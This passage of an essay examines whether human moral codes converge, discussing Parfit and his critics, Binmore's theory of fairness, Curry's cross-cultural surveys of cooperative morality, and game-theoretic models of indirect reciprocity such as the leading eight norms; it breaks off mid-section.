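The argument depends mostly on step 4. Suppose a flood is about to drown fifty people in the town, and the watchmen can save them by opening a sluice that will drown one shepherd. Suppose the optimific principles would permit this. (They might not, since people who feared such treatment would have little reason to trust the watchmen.) The shepherd has strong personal reasons to choose a principle that forbids it. Step 4 is true only if those reasons are not decisive, even though he knows he is the one who will die.

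Parfit bases step 4 on the view that people have both personal reasons, which favour themselves and those close to them, and impartial reasons, which favour whatever is best for all. The two are hard to weigh against each other precisely, so a person often has sufficient reasons to go either way. The shepherd could rationally choose either the principle that saved the fifty or the one that saved himself. But step 4 has to hold for every person under every optimific principle, so it isn't enough that people often have sufficient reasons to choose the impartial option. Parfit offers further arguments to close that gap, but his critics doubt that they succeed.

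Parfit accepts that the Kantian test fails on narrower views of reasons. If people had reason to pursue only their own good, or only what they would want after informed reflection, there would be no set of principles that everyone could rationally choose. The raiders' chief, who cares nothing for strangers, would choose principles that suit raiders. Parfit answers that the chief has reasons to care about strangers even if he does not. The proposal needs a much smaller assumption, since a pact can rest on the ordinary wish to be left in peace.

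### Otsuka, Wolf and Scanlon

In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Michael Otsuka (2009) rejects step 4. He disputes Parfit's claim that people choosing principles would lack decisive reasons to choose prohibitions on harming. In the flood case, his objection implies that the shepherd may have decisive reason to choose a principle that forbids the watchmen to drown him. The argument could then fail in two ways. If the townspeople also have sufficient reasons to choose that prohibition, everyone could rationally will a principle that isn't optimific. If they don't, no principle about sluices passes the test.

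A defender of Parfit can reply that nobody calls a man irrational for giving his life to save fifty neighbours, so his reasons for staying alive can't have been decisive. This is a good reply about the man's own sacrifice, but choosing to die is different from choosing a principle that lets watchmen drown people without asking them. Parfit draws a similar distinction when he says that a person could generously accept a smaller share but could not rationally choose a principle that imposed one. He would have to explain why the distinction matters when people are sharing salt but not when some of them will be drowned. He could point out that the unequal principle brings no gain in total benefit, while opening the sluice saves fifty lives. He and Otsuka disagree about whether a large enough gain always makes it rational to choose a principle that imposes a loss on the chooser.

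In a commentary printed in *On What Matters*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf objects that Parfit abandons the Kantian idea of respect for autonomy by considering what people *could* rationally consent to. That idea often condemns treating people in ways they haven't actually agreed to. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) answers that an act can be wrong because a person did not in fact consent, even if he could rationally have done so. To cover such cases, he suggests a "Rights Principle", under which everyone has a right not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. If drowning someone is one of those ways, the watchmen would have to ask the shepherd.

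Wolf also argues that Parfit's reasoning commits him to rejecting principles that protect autonomy, a charge Parfit answers at length in the book. Any rule consequentialist could answer that people live better when others may not decide what happens to them without their permission, so the optimific principles would include such a right. This may well be true, but the shepherd's protection would then depend on a calculation of how well everyone else lives.

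Wolf also doubts convergence itself. Parfit, borrowing an image from John Stuart Mill, compared rival theorists to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. According to a review published by The Great Ideas (2022), Wolf suggests that there may be no single peak, only a range that goes on indefinitely, and the reviewer thinks Parfit's answer is much too brief. Parfit later wrote that different moral theories might all be true, but not if they contradict one another. The lack of a single peak would matter less to the proposal than to Parfit, because the proposal needs only a few agreed terms.

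Parfit's dispute with Scanlon is about whether the number of people affected matters. Suppose doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or give each of a thousand people five more years. Scanlon holds that people can't reject a principle because of how many of them it would burden. Each person's complaint must be considered separately, so the loss of twenty years counts for more than any single loss of five. Parfit replies that the thousand would together lose 5,000 years and that their joint claim is stronger. He also wants Scanlon to allow objections to policies that would greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries. Such a policy might harm no particular person, because a different policy would have led to different people being born.

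Parfit thinks contractualism would support rule consequentialism if Scanlon gave up these two restrictions. Most readers will probably agree with him about the thousand patients. But the rule that each person's complaint must be considered separately also protects one person from a large loss when many others' small gains would add up to more. The shepherd and the tinker would lose this protection under the revision.

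McNaughton and Rawling point out that theories will agree if someone has modified them until they do, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. They add that Parfit's Kantian test presupposes reasons that exist independently of the rational will, which no traditional Kantian could accept. *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?* takes the same side, arguing that no genuinely Kantian theory could lead to consequentialism. Parfit compares himself to a captain who throws the cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew. The comparison is fair for some of his revisions, since the hotel owner case is a serious problem for Kant's test whether or not anybody wants it to agree with other theories. It is less convincing for his revisions to Scanlon's theory, because Scanlon meant to keep what Parfit discarded.

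If the argument succeeds, it unites repaired versions of three philosophical theories. Neither the clan's duty of vengeance nor the raiders' code is a version of any of them. Parfit could tell the chief which principles he has sufficient reasons to choose, but because these reasons are only sufficient, the chief could prefer other principles without being irrational. McNaughton and Rawling point out that personal reasons count when someone decides how to act but seem to lose their force when he chooses principles, so his reasons might favour one act and the principles he chose another. Parfit can say that an act's wrongness is an extra reason against it, but they reply that this counts the same considerations twice, once in choosing the principles and again in obeying them.

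Parfit's test could protect beings that take no part in choosing principles. McNaughton and Rawling criticise contractualism for giving animals a marginal moral status that depends on some person speaking for them. In Parfit's view, everyone has reasons to relieve the pain of any conscious being. People choosing principles would therefore have reasons to protect an ox.

### Binmore's deep structure of fairness

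Binmore dismisses reasons of that kind. He wants to explain how people actually settle who goes through a door first, how long each may speak or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, a lecture that summarises his theory, Binmore (2007) argues that all these everyday fairness norms share a "deep structure". He holds that people behave roughly as if they had bargained behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. He compares this with language, because he thinks different languages also share a common structure.

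In Binmore's account, people need fairness because they could live together in many workable ways and have to settle on one. Suppose Adam prefers boxing and Eve prefers ballet, but each would rather go with the other than go alone. Both going to the boxing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing plans alone, and so is both going to the ballet. If they face the choice every week, they can also take turns. Fear of losing the other's cooperation can sustain any of these arrangements, but it doesn't determine which one they adopt. Binmore thinks fairness evolved to settle such questions, much as a custom settles which side of the road to drive on.

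Binmore's account of its origins starts with food sharing. Vampire bats that fail to feed for about sixty hours are likely to die, and a bat will often regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate that has helped it before. Early human foragers faced a similar risk. Two foragers who agreed to share would not know in advance which would come home empty-handed on a given day, so each had to consider both positions. Family life gave them practice in valuing other people's gains, though less than their own. In evolutionary terms, a full cousin's success counts for one-eighth of one's own. Binmore suggests that people combined the two abilities, moving from "What if I am the unlucky one?" to "What if I were you?", and extended this from relatives to outsiders whom they treated as honorary kin.

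To answer the question, they must compare one person's gains with another's. They do this using weights that Binmore calls "social indices". Under his rule, a division is fair when each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to that person's weight. If the herder has weight *a* and the guildsman weight *b*, the herder gets 10*a*/(*a* + *b*) of the ten sacks and the guildsman gets the rest.

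| Weights, herder to guildsman | Herder | Guildsman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 6 |

People in two valleys could use the same procedure and reach different divisions, and each group would think the other's division unfair. Under Parfit's argument, the division is five sacks each in both valleys.

Even the formula depends on whether an outside authority enforces the bargain. Binmore derives proportional shares by assuming that none does. If a powerful and impartial authority did, he thinks the same veil would lead to a utilitarian rule, which divides each person's gain by his weight and then maximises the total. With weights of 2 for the herder and 3 for the guildsman, a sack would count for 1/2 if it went to the herder and 1/3 if it went to the guildsman, so the herder would get all ten sacks.

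People pick up their weights by unconsciously imitating those they admire, and Binmore says the weights reflect a society's power structure. In his view, fairness is a way of choosing among possible balances of power, not a substitute for power. The status quo can also favour the strong. If the guildsman already has twenty sacks and the herder two, an equal split of ten more leaves them with twenty-five and seven, and the rule counts this as fair.

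Someone could make the theory fit almost any division by choosing the weights afterwards. A split of one and nine, for example, fits weights in the ratio 1 to 9. But the theory is testable because Binmore predicts that need, ability, effort and social status will each shift fair shares in the same direction in every well-established society. For instance, he expects people everywhere to think it fair that someone of high status gets the smaller share, which anthropologists could find to be false.

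### Criticisms of the evolutionary story

In a comment published with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that people bargain behind a veil even in their imaginations. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, he says, the one who arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this convention because they expect others to follow it, and they resent anyone who breaks it. Both facts can be explained without supposing that drivers compare one another's gains or imagine being someone else. The convention probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many situations.

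Binmore agrees that social norms usually develop gradually, but he insists that fairness norms are a special case and that Rawls's device captures something real about them. He also admits that his method is speculative. Sugden's explanation is simpler and seems enough for traffic, but less obviously so for cases where people adjust shares to need or effort, because a rule about who came first takes no account of either.

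*The evolution of fairness norms* (Seabright, 2006) raises a different problem for Binmore, who assumes that people care only about themselves. This assumption forces him to claim that hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough to punish cheats reliably. But if surveillance already kept everyone in line, it is hard to explain why a sense of justice evolved at all. Binmore can answer that surveillance only enforces a division and doesn't determine which division to enforce. That explains why people would need a shared rule, but not why anyone would feel strongly about it when nobody was looking.

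His evidence for a universal structure comes mainly from foraging peoples in places as far apart as the Kalahari and Greenland, who shared food, especially meat, very equally. He warns that infanticide and murder were also common among them. People can therefore share food fairly and still kill one another often, but the proposal's second premise requires protection from harm. He also doubts that anyone would find universal principles beneath the social contracts that arose after people took up farming.

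Binmore doesn't expect the deep structure to help the powerless. He thinks reformers would have gained nothing by calling for the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle believed that barbarians were natural slaves. Two Athenian citizens could have used his rule to divide a harvest fairly between themselves while still keeping slaves.

The structure is also specifically human. Binmore says that if people had evolved to share in some other way, they would find those norms just as solid as their present ones. An agent that had never needed to insure against hunger might never have developed anything like the veil of ignorance.

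## What the moral codes of human societies have in common

Binmore's main evidence for a universal sense of fairness is food sharing. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks food sharing is one of several problems of cooperation, each of which has given rise to moral rules. According to his theory, morality-as-cooperation, morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human life. Some are instincts, and others are inventions, such as contracts.

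The theory predicts that people in every society will regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. Anthropological records could contradict this prediction, so the theory is a testable version of the first premise.

### Seven problems of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) take the seven problems in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* from evolutionary biology and game theory. In each problem, all the parties can benefit if they behave in the right way.

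One problem is how to treat kin. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread if the benefit to copies of the gene outweighs the cost of helping. Biologists write this as *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the animals are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Binmore gives *r* as 1/8 for a full cousin, so helping a cousin meets this condition only if the cousin gains more than eight times what the helper loses. The theory predicts that people will praise those who care for their children and help their relatives, and condemn incest.

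People who aren't related can also benefit from one another. If they want to hunt or build together, they have to settle on a plan, like Binmore's couple choosing between boxing and ballet, so the theory predicts praise for teamwork, following local customs and loyalty to the group. If they trade favours, one of them can take the benefit and give nothing back, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the theory also predicts praise for people who return favours, pay debts, make amends and take revenge.

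The other four behaviours are ways to settle a dispute without a damaging fight. Suppose two herders want the same meadow. Each can show how strong and fearless he is, and the weaker can back down, so the theory predicts that people will admire bravery and deference to superiors. They can instead divide the meadow, or leave it to whoever was already using it, so the theory also predicts praise for fair division and respect for property.

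"Cooperation" has a very wide meaning here. A herder who gives up a whole meadow because his neighbour is stronger counts as cooperating, since both men avoid a fight, even though the neighbour gets all the land.

### The survey of 60 societies

To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues drew on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of particular societies. They used an existing random sample of 60 well-documented societies from six world regions. Its compilers had tried to limit double counting of customs that one people had simply copied from a neighbour. For each society, the archive had to contain at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had to have lived there for more than a year and known the language.

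The archive's indexers had already labelled its paragraphs by subject. Curry and colleagues took those labelled "Ethics" or "Norms" and found more with keyword searches. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and decided, for each of the seven behaviours, whether the text presented it as good or bad. They looked for words such as "virtuous", "duty" and "shameful".

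This gave them 1,426 paragraphs with relevant material, which a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded independently. The three coders resolved all their disagreements through discussion. This left 761 paragraphs containing 962 moral judgments about the seven behaviours, of which 961, or 99.9 percent, were positive.

| Behaviour | Positive judgments | Negative judgments | Societies with positive evidence (of 60) |
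|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping the group | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |

The 99.9 percent is a share of the judgments in written passages, not of societies or people. The coders found evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and for only one each among the Somali and the Khasi. But they found no society that condemned any of the seven overall, and the values appeared about equally often in every region. Curry and colleagues conclude that Hume, not Locke, was right about moral agreement.

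A society may hold a value that its ethnographic record doesn't mention. The ethnographers weren't collecting evidence for this theory, and the coders tended to find more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. But a missing mention isn't evidence of agreement, and the evidence on fair division comes from only nine societies. If a quarter of all societies thought it wrong to divide disputed resources, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about one time in thirteen. The evidence on property is far stronger because it comes from 54 societies, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly include some such societies if a quarter of them disagreed.

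The coding rules also made praise easy to find, because a passage that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a positive judgment, even if the phrase was the ethnographer's own. The third coder often disagreed with the authors at first. Their agreement was 0.58 overall, 0.75 for property and only 0.14 for fair division, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for fair division was low mainly because the third coder had counted any kind of sharing. All the disagreements were about whether a passage was relevant, not whether it expressed praise or blame, which makes the lack of negative judgments more reliable than the exact number of positive ones. However, the third coder saw only paragraphs the authors had already picked out, and so could not have caught a negative judgment they had missed in the other 2,034.

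More generally, according to *Gods are watching and so what?*, studies that code ethnographic sources suffer from systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative samples of societies and outdated coding schemes.

The one negative judgment comes from the Chuuk, a people of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported in 1977 that they admired open theft because it "shows a person's dominance" and proves that others can't intimidate him. Seven other passages show the Chuuk approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues suggest that, in the case of open theft, displaying strength took priority over respecting property, though both are kinds of cooperation.

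This reading may be right, but almost any exception could be explained in the same way. The theory is consistent with people condemning a cooperative act when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank. It is also consistent with people praising an uncooperative act that makes larger cooperation possible, as when an employee disobeys her boss to report a crime. The Chuuk case doesn't obviously fit, because a man who openly robs his neighbour may gain a reputation, but it isn't clear what larger cooperation results. To rule out after-the-fact explanations, researchers would have to predict which value will take priority in a given society.

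### A word count across 256 societies

Hand coding is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry replaced the coders with a program that counts words (*Moral universals*, 2024). They listed words and phrases for each of the seven values, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness. They made separate lists for the corresponding vices, including "cowardly" and "deadbeat dad". They ran the program on every paragraph labelled "Ethics" in the archive, a total of 9,653 paragraphs from 256 societies, including the original 60.

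They checked the program against the earlier hand coding of 2,436 of these paragraphs. It was right about 80 percent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because most paragraphs contain nothing relevant to a given value. For instance, the human coders marked 138 paragraphs as showing family values. The program marked 579, and only 110 of those were among the 138.

The table shows the percentage of societies in which the human coders and the program found each value.

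| Value | Original 60, human coders | Original 60, program | Other 196, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The program overcounted every value except property. (Its bravery list also covered generosity, so its bravery figures aren't directly comparable.) Alfano and colleagues argue that it overcounts by about the same amount in the original 60 societies and the other 196, since the percentage of moral words in a paragraph barely differs between the two groups. They infer that the seven values are roughly as common in the 196 as in the 60. But the program's figures are between 7 and 19 percentage points lower for the 196.

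The program doesn't distinguish praise from blame, which is a more serious limitation. It would give the same score to a passage saying that helping your family is good and one saying that it is bad. The study therefore shows that ethnographers writing about ethics in most societies use words to do with family, debts and ownership. The evidence that people approve of the seven behaviours still comes from the original 60 societies. The study is also not an independent test, because Curry is one of its three authors.

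The passages that the paper's authors read for themselves may be its most informative part, and several of them describe admired thefts. Among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle is a source of pride. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, relatives treat it as a good joke when boys rob another village's gardens. Among the Sarakatsani, who are Greek herders, even the victims of an animal thief admire him if he isn't caught. Pashtun parents encourage children to steal from other houses and from one another. The Bedouin and Wogeo cases fit a rule against theft that protects only members of the group, but the Pashtun case is harder to explain that way.

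The same search turned up the !Kung San of southern Africa, who weren't among the original 60 societies. They have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and their heroes are healers. An ethnographer also reported that the Navajo see no moral obligation to return a gift, and quoted one who had told him, "Thanks, you can do it again some day". But another ethnographer had described them as scrupulous about repaying every debt. Alfano and colleagues think these cases mostly show the seven values competing with one another. That would explain the thefts better than it explains the !Kung, who seem to place little value on a fighter's bravery.

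### Questionnaires and an experiment

Psychologists have also turned the theory into a questionnaire. One half asks how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and the other asks for moral judgments. Nejat and Hazrati (2025), in *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, gave a 42-question Persian version to people online. For the relevance half, they report scores above 0.70 on a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions. A preprint, *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil*, describes a first test with 223 people. The judgment half has done less well. According to *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* (2021), it did not fit the data well even in the study that introduced the questionnaire.

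These tests mostly check whether people's moral concerns divide into seven separate kinds. An Iranian could answer every question about property consistently and still not care much about it.

*Homo cooperans* (2026) reports how people behave rather than what they praise. In an experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, pairs of players could cooperate for real rewards, and about two-thirds of people chose to. Their choices depended on what they believed others would do, their preferences, and their sense of what they ought to do, but how much each mattered varied between countries. The result fits the idea that people everywhere value cooperation. But about a third of people didn't cooperate, and a pact between the clan and the guild would have to allow for that.

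### Praise for cooperation and protection from harm

In an article for ProSocial World (2018), Curry wrote that everyone agrees that promoting the common good is right, and that appreciating this could help people of different cultures understand one another. This is close to the proposal, but it doesn't specify who is included in the common good. The survey of 60 societies mostly measured whether people praise those who help their own family, group and superiors. It did not measure whether they condemn killing or protect strangers.

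Some of the coding rules counted violence as cooperation. Avenging a relative's death counted as helping kin, and going to war to defend the group counted as helping the group. Respecting property meant not stealing "from your group at least". The raiders' code would therefore provide plenty of positive evidence, as would a passage praising a blood feud. In an older dataset that Curry and colleagues cite as support for reciprocity, kin groups could legitimately take vengeance in 90 of 168 societies, and in 38 of them it was a moral duty.

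In a comment printed with the survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that a ban on harm may be more basic than any of this. He suspects that a visitor who punched someone in the face would have a lot to explain in any community. He adds that even the youngest babies psychologists can test disapprove of physical attacks, whereas children come to value bravery or respect possessions later.

In their reply, Curry and colleagues deny that harm is a basic moral wrong. Their theory predicts that people will condemn harm that undermines cooperation, such as battery, and approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment and self-defence. It also predicts that people will see some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. If they are right, the evidence for the first premise also gives a reason to doubt the second, at least for anyone outside the group. Bloom's view would suit the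 proposal much better, but he supports it with an intuition and some studies of babies rather than a survey of societies.

One of the earlier studies listed in a supplement to the survey comes closer to the second premise. Participants in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia said how serious they considered various antisocial offences. Curry and colleagues quote the study's finding of a "general consensus" about how far to tolerate each act and how severely to punish it. But all six countries were large modern states, and a person can want a severe sentence for robbery without caring much about robberies elsewhere.

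People seem to care less about wrongs that happen elsewhere. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues tested whether people in five small-scale societies and two large ones judge a wrong less harshly if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. They found substantial evidence that moral judgment is parochial in this way. A herder might sincerely condemn robbery and still care little about a robbery two valleys away.

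### Moral rules that don't seem to be about cooperation

Bloom also objects that people moralise about much more than cooperation. They care how others treat the dead, for instance, and he believes no society is indifferent to masturbation or infidelity. He doubts that people who are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig are upset because the man is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the survey, cite the Indian ban on killing cows and the widespread ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides.

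The survey couldn't settle this, because the coders looked only for the seven behaviours. They would have passed over a rule about corpses no matter how strongly people felt about it. Curry and colleagues say they came across moral views about honesty, chastity, hard work and hospitality, which the theory has yet to explain. Their results support the claim that people regard cooperative acts as moral, but not the further claim that everything people regard as moral is cooperative.

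Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop, is the rival theory best known for including other rules. The version Curry and colleagues discuss has five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, morality-as-cooperation neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions, which the purity category covers. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes an attempt to build categories without starting from a theory, using old inventories of acts that people believed the gods would punish.

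Curry and colleagues accept that they may not be able to explain all of morality, but they think many apparent exceptions will turn out to involve cooperation. Infidelity breaks an agreement between partners. Careless disposal of corpses can spread disease. Hindus, who call the cow their mother, may protect cows because they regard them as family. Masturbation may be shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a partner.

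The explanation of infidelity is convincing, but the one about masturbation seems strained. With seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, a theorist could probably find one behind almost any rule. Curry and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses to be tested, and until they are, Bloom's objection stands. It weakens the theory more than the proposal, since a pact can leave out such rules, just as it can leave out the monks' ban on meat.

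Another of Bloom's examples causes more trouble for the proposal. He has utilitarian friends who think kinship carries no special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for societies with such views and found none, so these people are outliers. That is a fair defence of a theory about societies, but the first premise is about all moral systems, including a utilitarian's. The seven values may be universal among societies but not among moral systems.

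### The same values in a different order

Even if every society held all seven values, societies could still disagree about which matters most. The philosopher David Wong, in his comment on the survey, cites a passage in which Confucius says that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi says that a son should follow what is right, not his father, when the two conflict. Both men valued family and public justice, but they would have given the son opposite advice.

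Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present in a society, not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values conflicted. From reading the passages, they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others put the group first. Some had an overwhelming duty of revenge, while in others the wish to keep the group together outweighed it. Besides the passage on the Chuuk, they found 18 that described conflicts among the seven values, and half of these were between family and group.

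People may also apply the same value in whatever way suits them. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then divided their joint earnings. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

Curry answers that the theory predicts all of this. People will prefer the cooperative arrangements that benefit them most, and societies will put more weight on the kinds of cooperation most valuable in their circumstances. The theory predicts, for example, that herders who depend on cousins to guard scattered animals will put family first. Neither the hand-coded survey nor the word count tested this prediction, as both papers acknowledge.

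If societies share moral values but rank them differently, that would explain why they disagree, but not what they should do about it. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of feuds in Montenegro, where outsiders to a feud badly wanted peace but deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. These people shared a language, a territory and a moral code, and still couldn't easily say whether the killing should stop. A pact would need its members to put restraint above revenge, and evidence that they praise both can't show that they would.

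### Intentions, driverless cars and diverging values

Other research has found large moral differences between societies, though much of it doesn't contradict Curry's claim. Societies differ, for example, in how they judge accidents. ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers* lists the distinction between intended and accidental harm as a possible moral universal, but points out that most comparative studies have covered only large industrial societies. In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies, eight small-scale and two Western, by asking people to judge stories in which the wrongdoer's intentions varied. People in all ten took intentions into account to some degree, but how much they did so varied widely between societies and also depended on the kind of wrong.

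This difference is easy to overstate. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe people in Madagascar who expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. The whole community has to help repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that the same people still understand how intentions affect blame, including in cases of incest. They are dealing with two issues at once, who is to blame and what the act means for society.

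These findings concern how people assign blame, so they are compatible with universal praise for the seven behaviours, but they would still matter to a pact. If a guildsman's cart accidentally killed a herder's child, the guild might see a tragedy and the clan a breach of the pact, even though both accepted a rule against killing.

In the Moral Machine survey, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website which of two groups a driverless car should spare when it was about to crash. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. On the whole, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the countries fell into three broad clusters, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern, and the preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others. The visitors chose to take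 part and needed internet access, so they didn't represent their countries very well.

Like the conflict between family and group, this is a difference in ranking. It doesn't conflict with the claim that everyone praises cooperation, since none of the choices involved returning a favour or respecting property. But it shows that people who all want to save lives can disagree about which lives to save. They may also disagree about whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several others. Smith and Kurzban, citing work on the trolley problem, say that people judge it wrong to sacrifice one person to save five, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. The shepherd whom the watchmen might drown to save the town would have reason to ask whether his neighbours accept such sacrifices before he joined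 their pact.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed survey answers that 406,185 people in 76 national cultures gave between 1981 and 2022. It found that values diverged overall, although some social scientists had expected non-Western countries to adopt Western values as the world modernised. Values diverged most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and the gap was especially wide between rich Western countries and the rest. Countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout the period, while neighbouring countries grew more alike over time.

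This counts against the hope that trade and prosperity will bring moral codes together without further effort. It doesn't refute the claim that people everywhere praise the seven behaviours, because countries can move apart on self-expression while all still teach children to repay their debts. Tolerance matters more to the proposal than several of Curry's seven values do, because the tinker isn't anyone's cousin, comrade or chief and so depends on people tolerating an outsider.

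## Which moral systems keep cooperation stable in models

Tolerance alone gives the tinker little security if mistreating him has no consequences. He may never see the same household again, so he can't return a favour or punish a theft. But households talk to each other, and if neighbours help a family that sheltered him and refuse to help one that robbed him, every family has a reason to treat him well, whether or not it expects him back. This is called indirect reciprocity because people help those who have helped others, whereas in direct reciprocity they help those who have helped them personally.

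Researchers use mathematical models to work out which moral codes could keep cooperation stable. The people in these models are far simpler than real people, but the models let researchers test whether every code that sustains cooperation must have something in common, which no survey of societies can establish.

### How a good name pays

Most of the models use the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give someone else a larger benefit *b*. Suppose a night's shelter costs a household 1 and is worth 3 to a traveller. In a single encounter, a household that cares only about its own payoff turns the traveller away.

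*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which people take turns giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice. Let γ be the weight a person gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. If everyone helps only those with a clean record, a person who helps gives up *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, so helping is worthwhile when γ is at least *c*/*b*. In the shelter example, the next round has to count at least a third as much as this one.

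This depends on people learning how others have behaved. If only the two people involved know what happened, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to help. The same is true if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even when everyone learns what everyone else did, universal refusal is still a second equilibrium, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody helps anyone.

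In these models, a "moral system" is a strategy paired with a social norm. The strategy determines when a person helps, and the norm determines whether onlookers call that person good or bad afterwards.

The simplest norm, image scoring, counts anyone who helps as good and anyone who refuses as bad. It doesn't distinguish punishment from exploitation, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains. A guildsman who refuses to help a known cheat loses his good reputation, just as he would for refusing an honest man. People therefore do better by leaving the punishment of cheats to others.

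### The leading eight

In 2004 the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for norms that avoid this problem. In their model, a donor chooses whether to help based on whether each of the two people has a good or bad reputation. That gives four kinds of encounter and 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. The donor is then judged good or bad based on both reputations and whether they helped, which gives eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. Of the 4,096 combinations of strategy and norm, only eight both sustained a high level of cooperation and resisted every alternative strategy. Researchers call them the "leading eight". According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, they bring payoffs close to the maximum even when people make mistakes and the benefit of help is only slightly larger than its cost.

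In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) list four principles that the eight share. Good people help good people and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person can refuse to help a bad one without becoming bad. A bad person can become good again by helping a good one. Glynatsi and colleagues think people mostly behave in line with these principles, though the evidence is mixed on whether they excuse someone who refuses to help a bad person.

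The principles leave three judgments open, and two possible answers to each make eight norms.

| | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | What a bad person does on meeting another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1 (Standing)** | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| **L2 (Consistent Standing)** | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |
| **L3 (Simple Standing)** | Good | Good | Good | Refuses |
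| **L4** | Good | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| **L5** | Bad | Good | Good | Refuses |
| **L6 (Stern Judging)** | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| **L7 (Staying)** | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuses |
| **L8 (Judging)** | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. Helping means giving something up, so a person in bad standing helps another only if helping would restore his good standing and refusing would not.

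In four of the eight moral systems, a good person who helps a bad one stays good, while in the rest he becomes bad. Either rule can keep cooperation stable in the donation game.

### A million moral systems and three dilemmas

People in the valley face other dilemmas besides the donation game, so Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested moral systems in three kinds of dilemma. In each, two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets *S* and the defector gets *T*.

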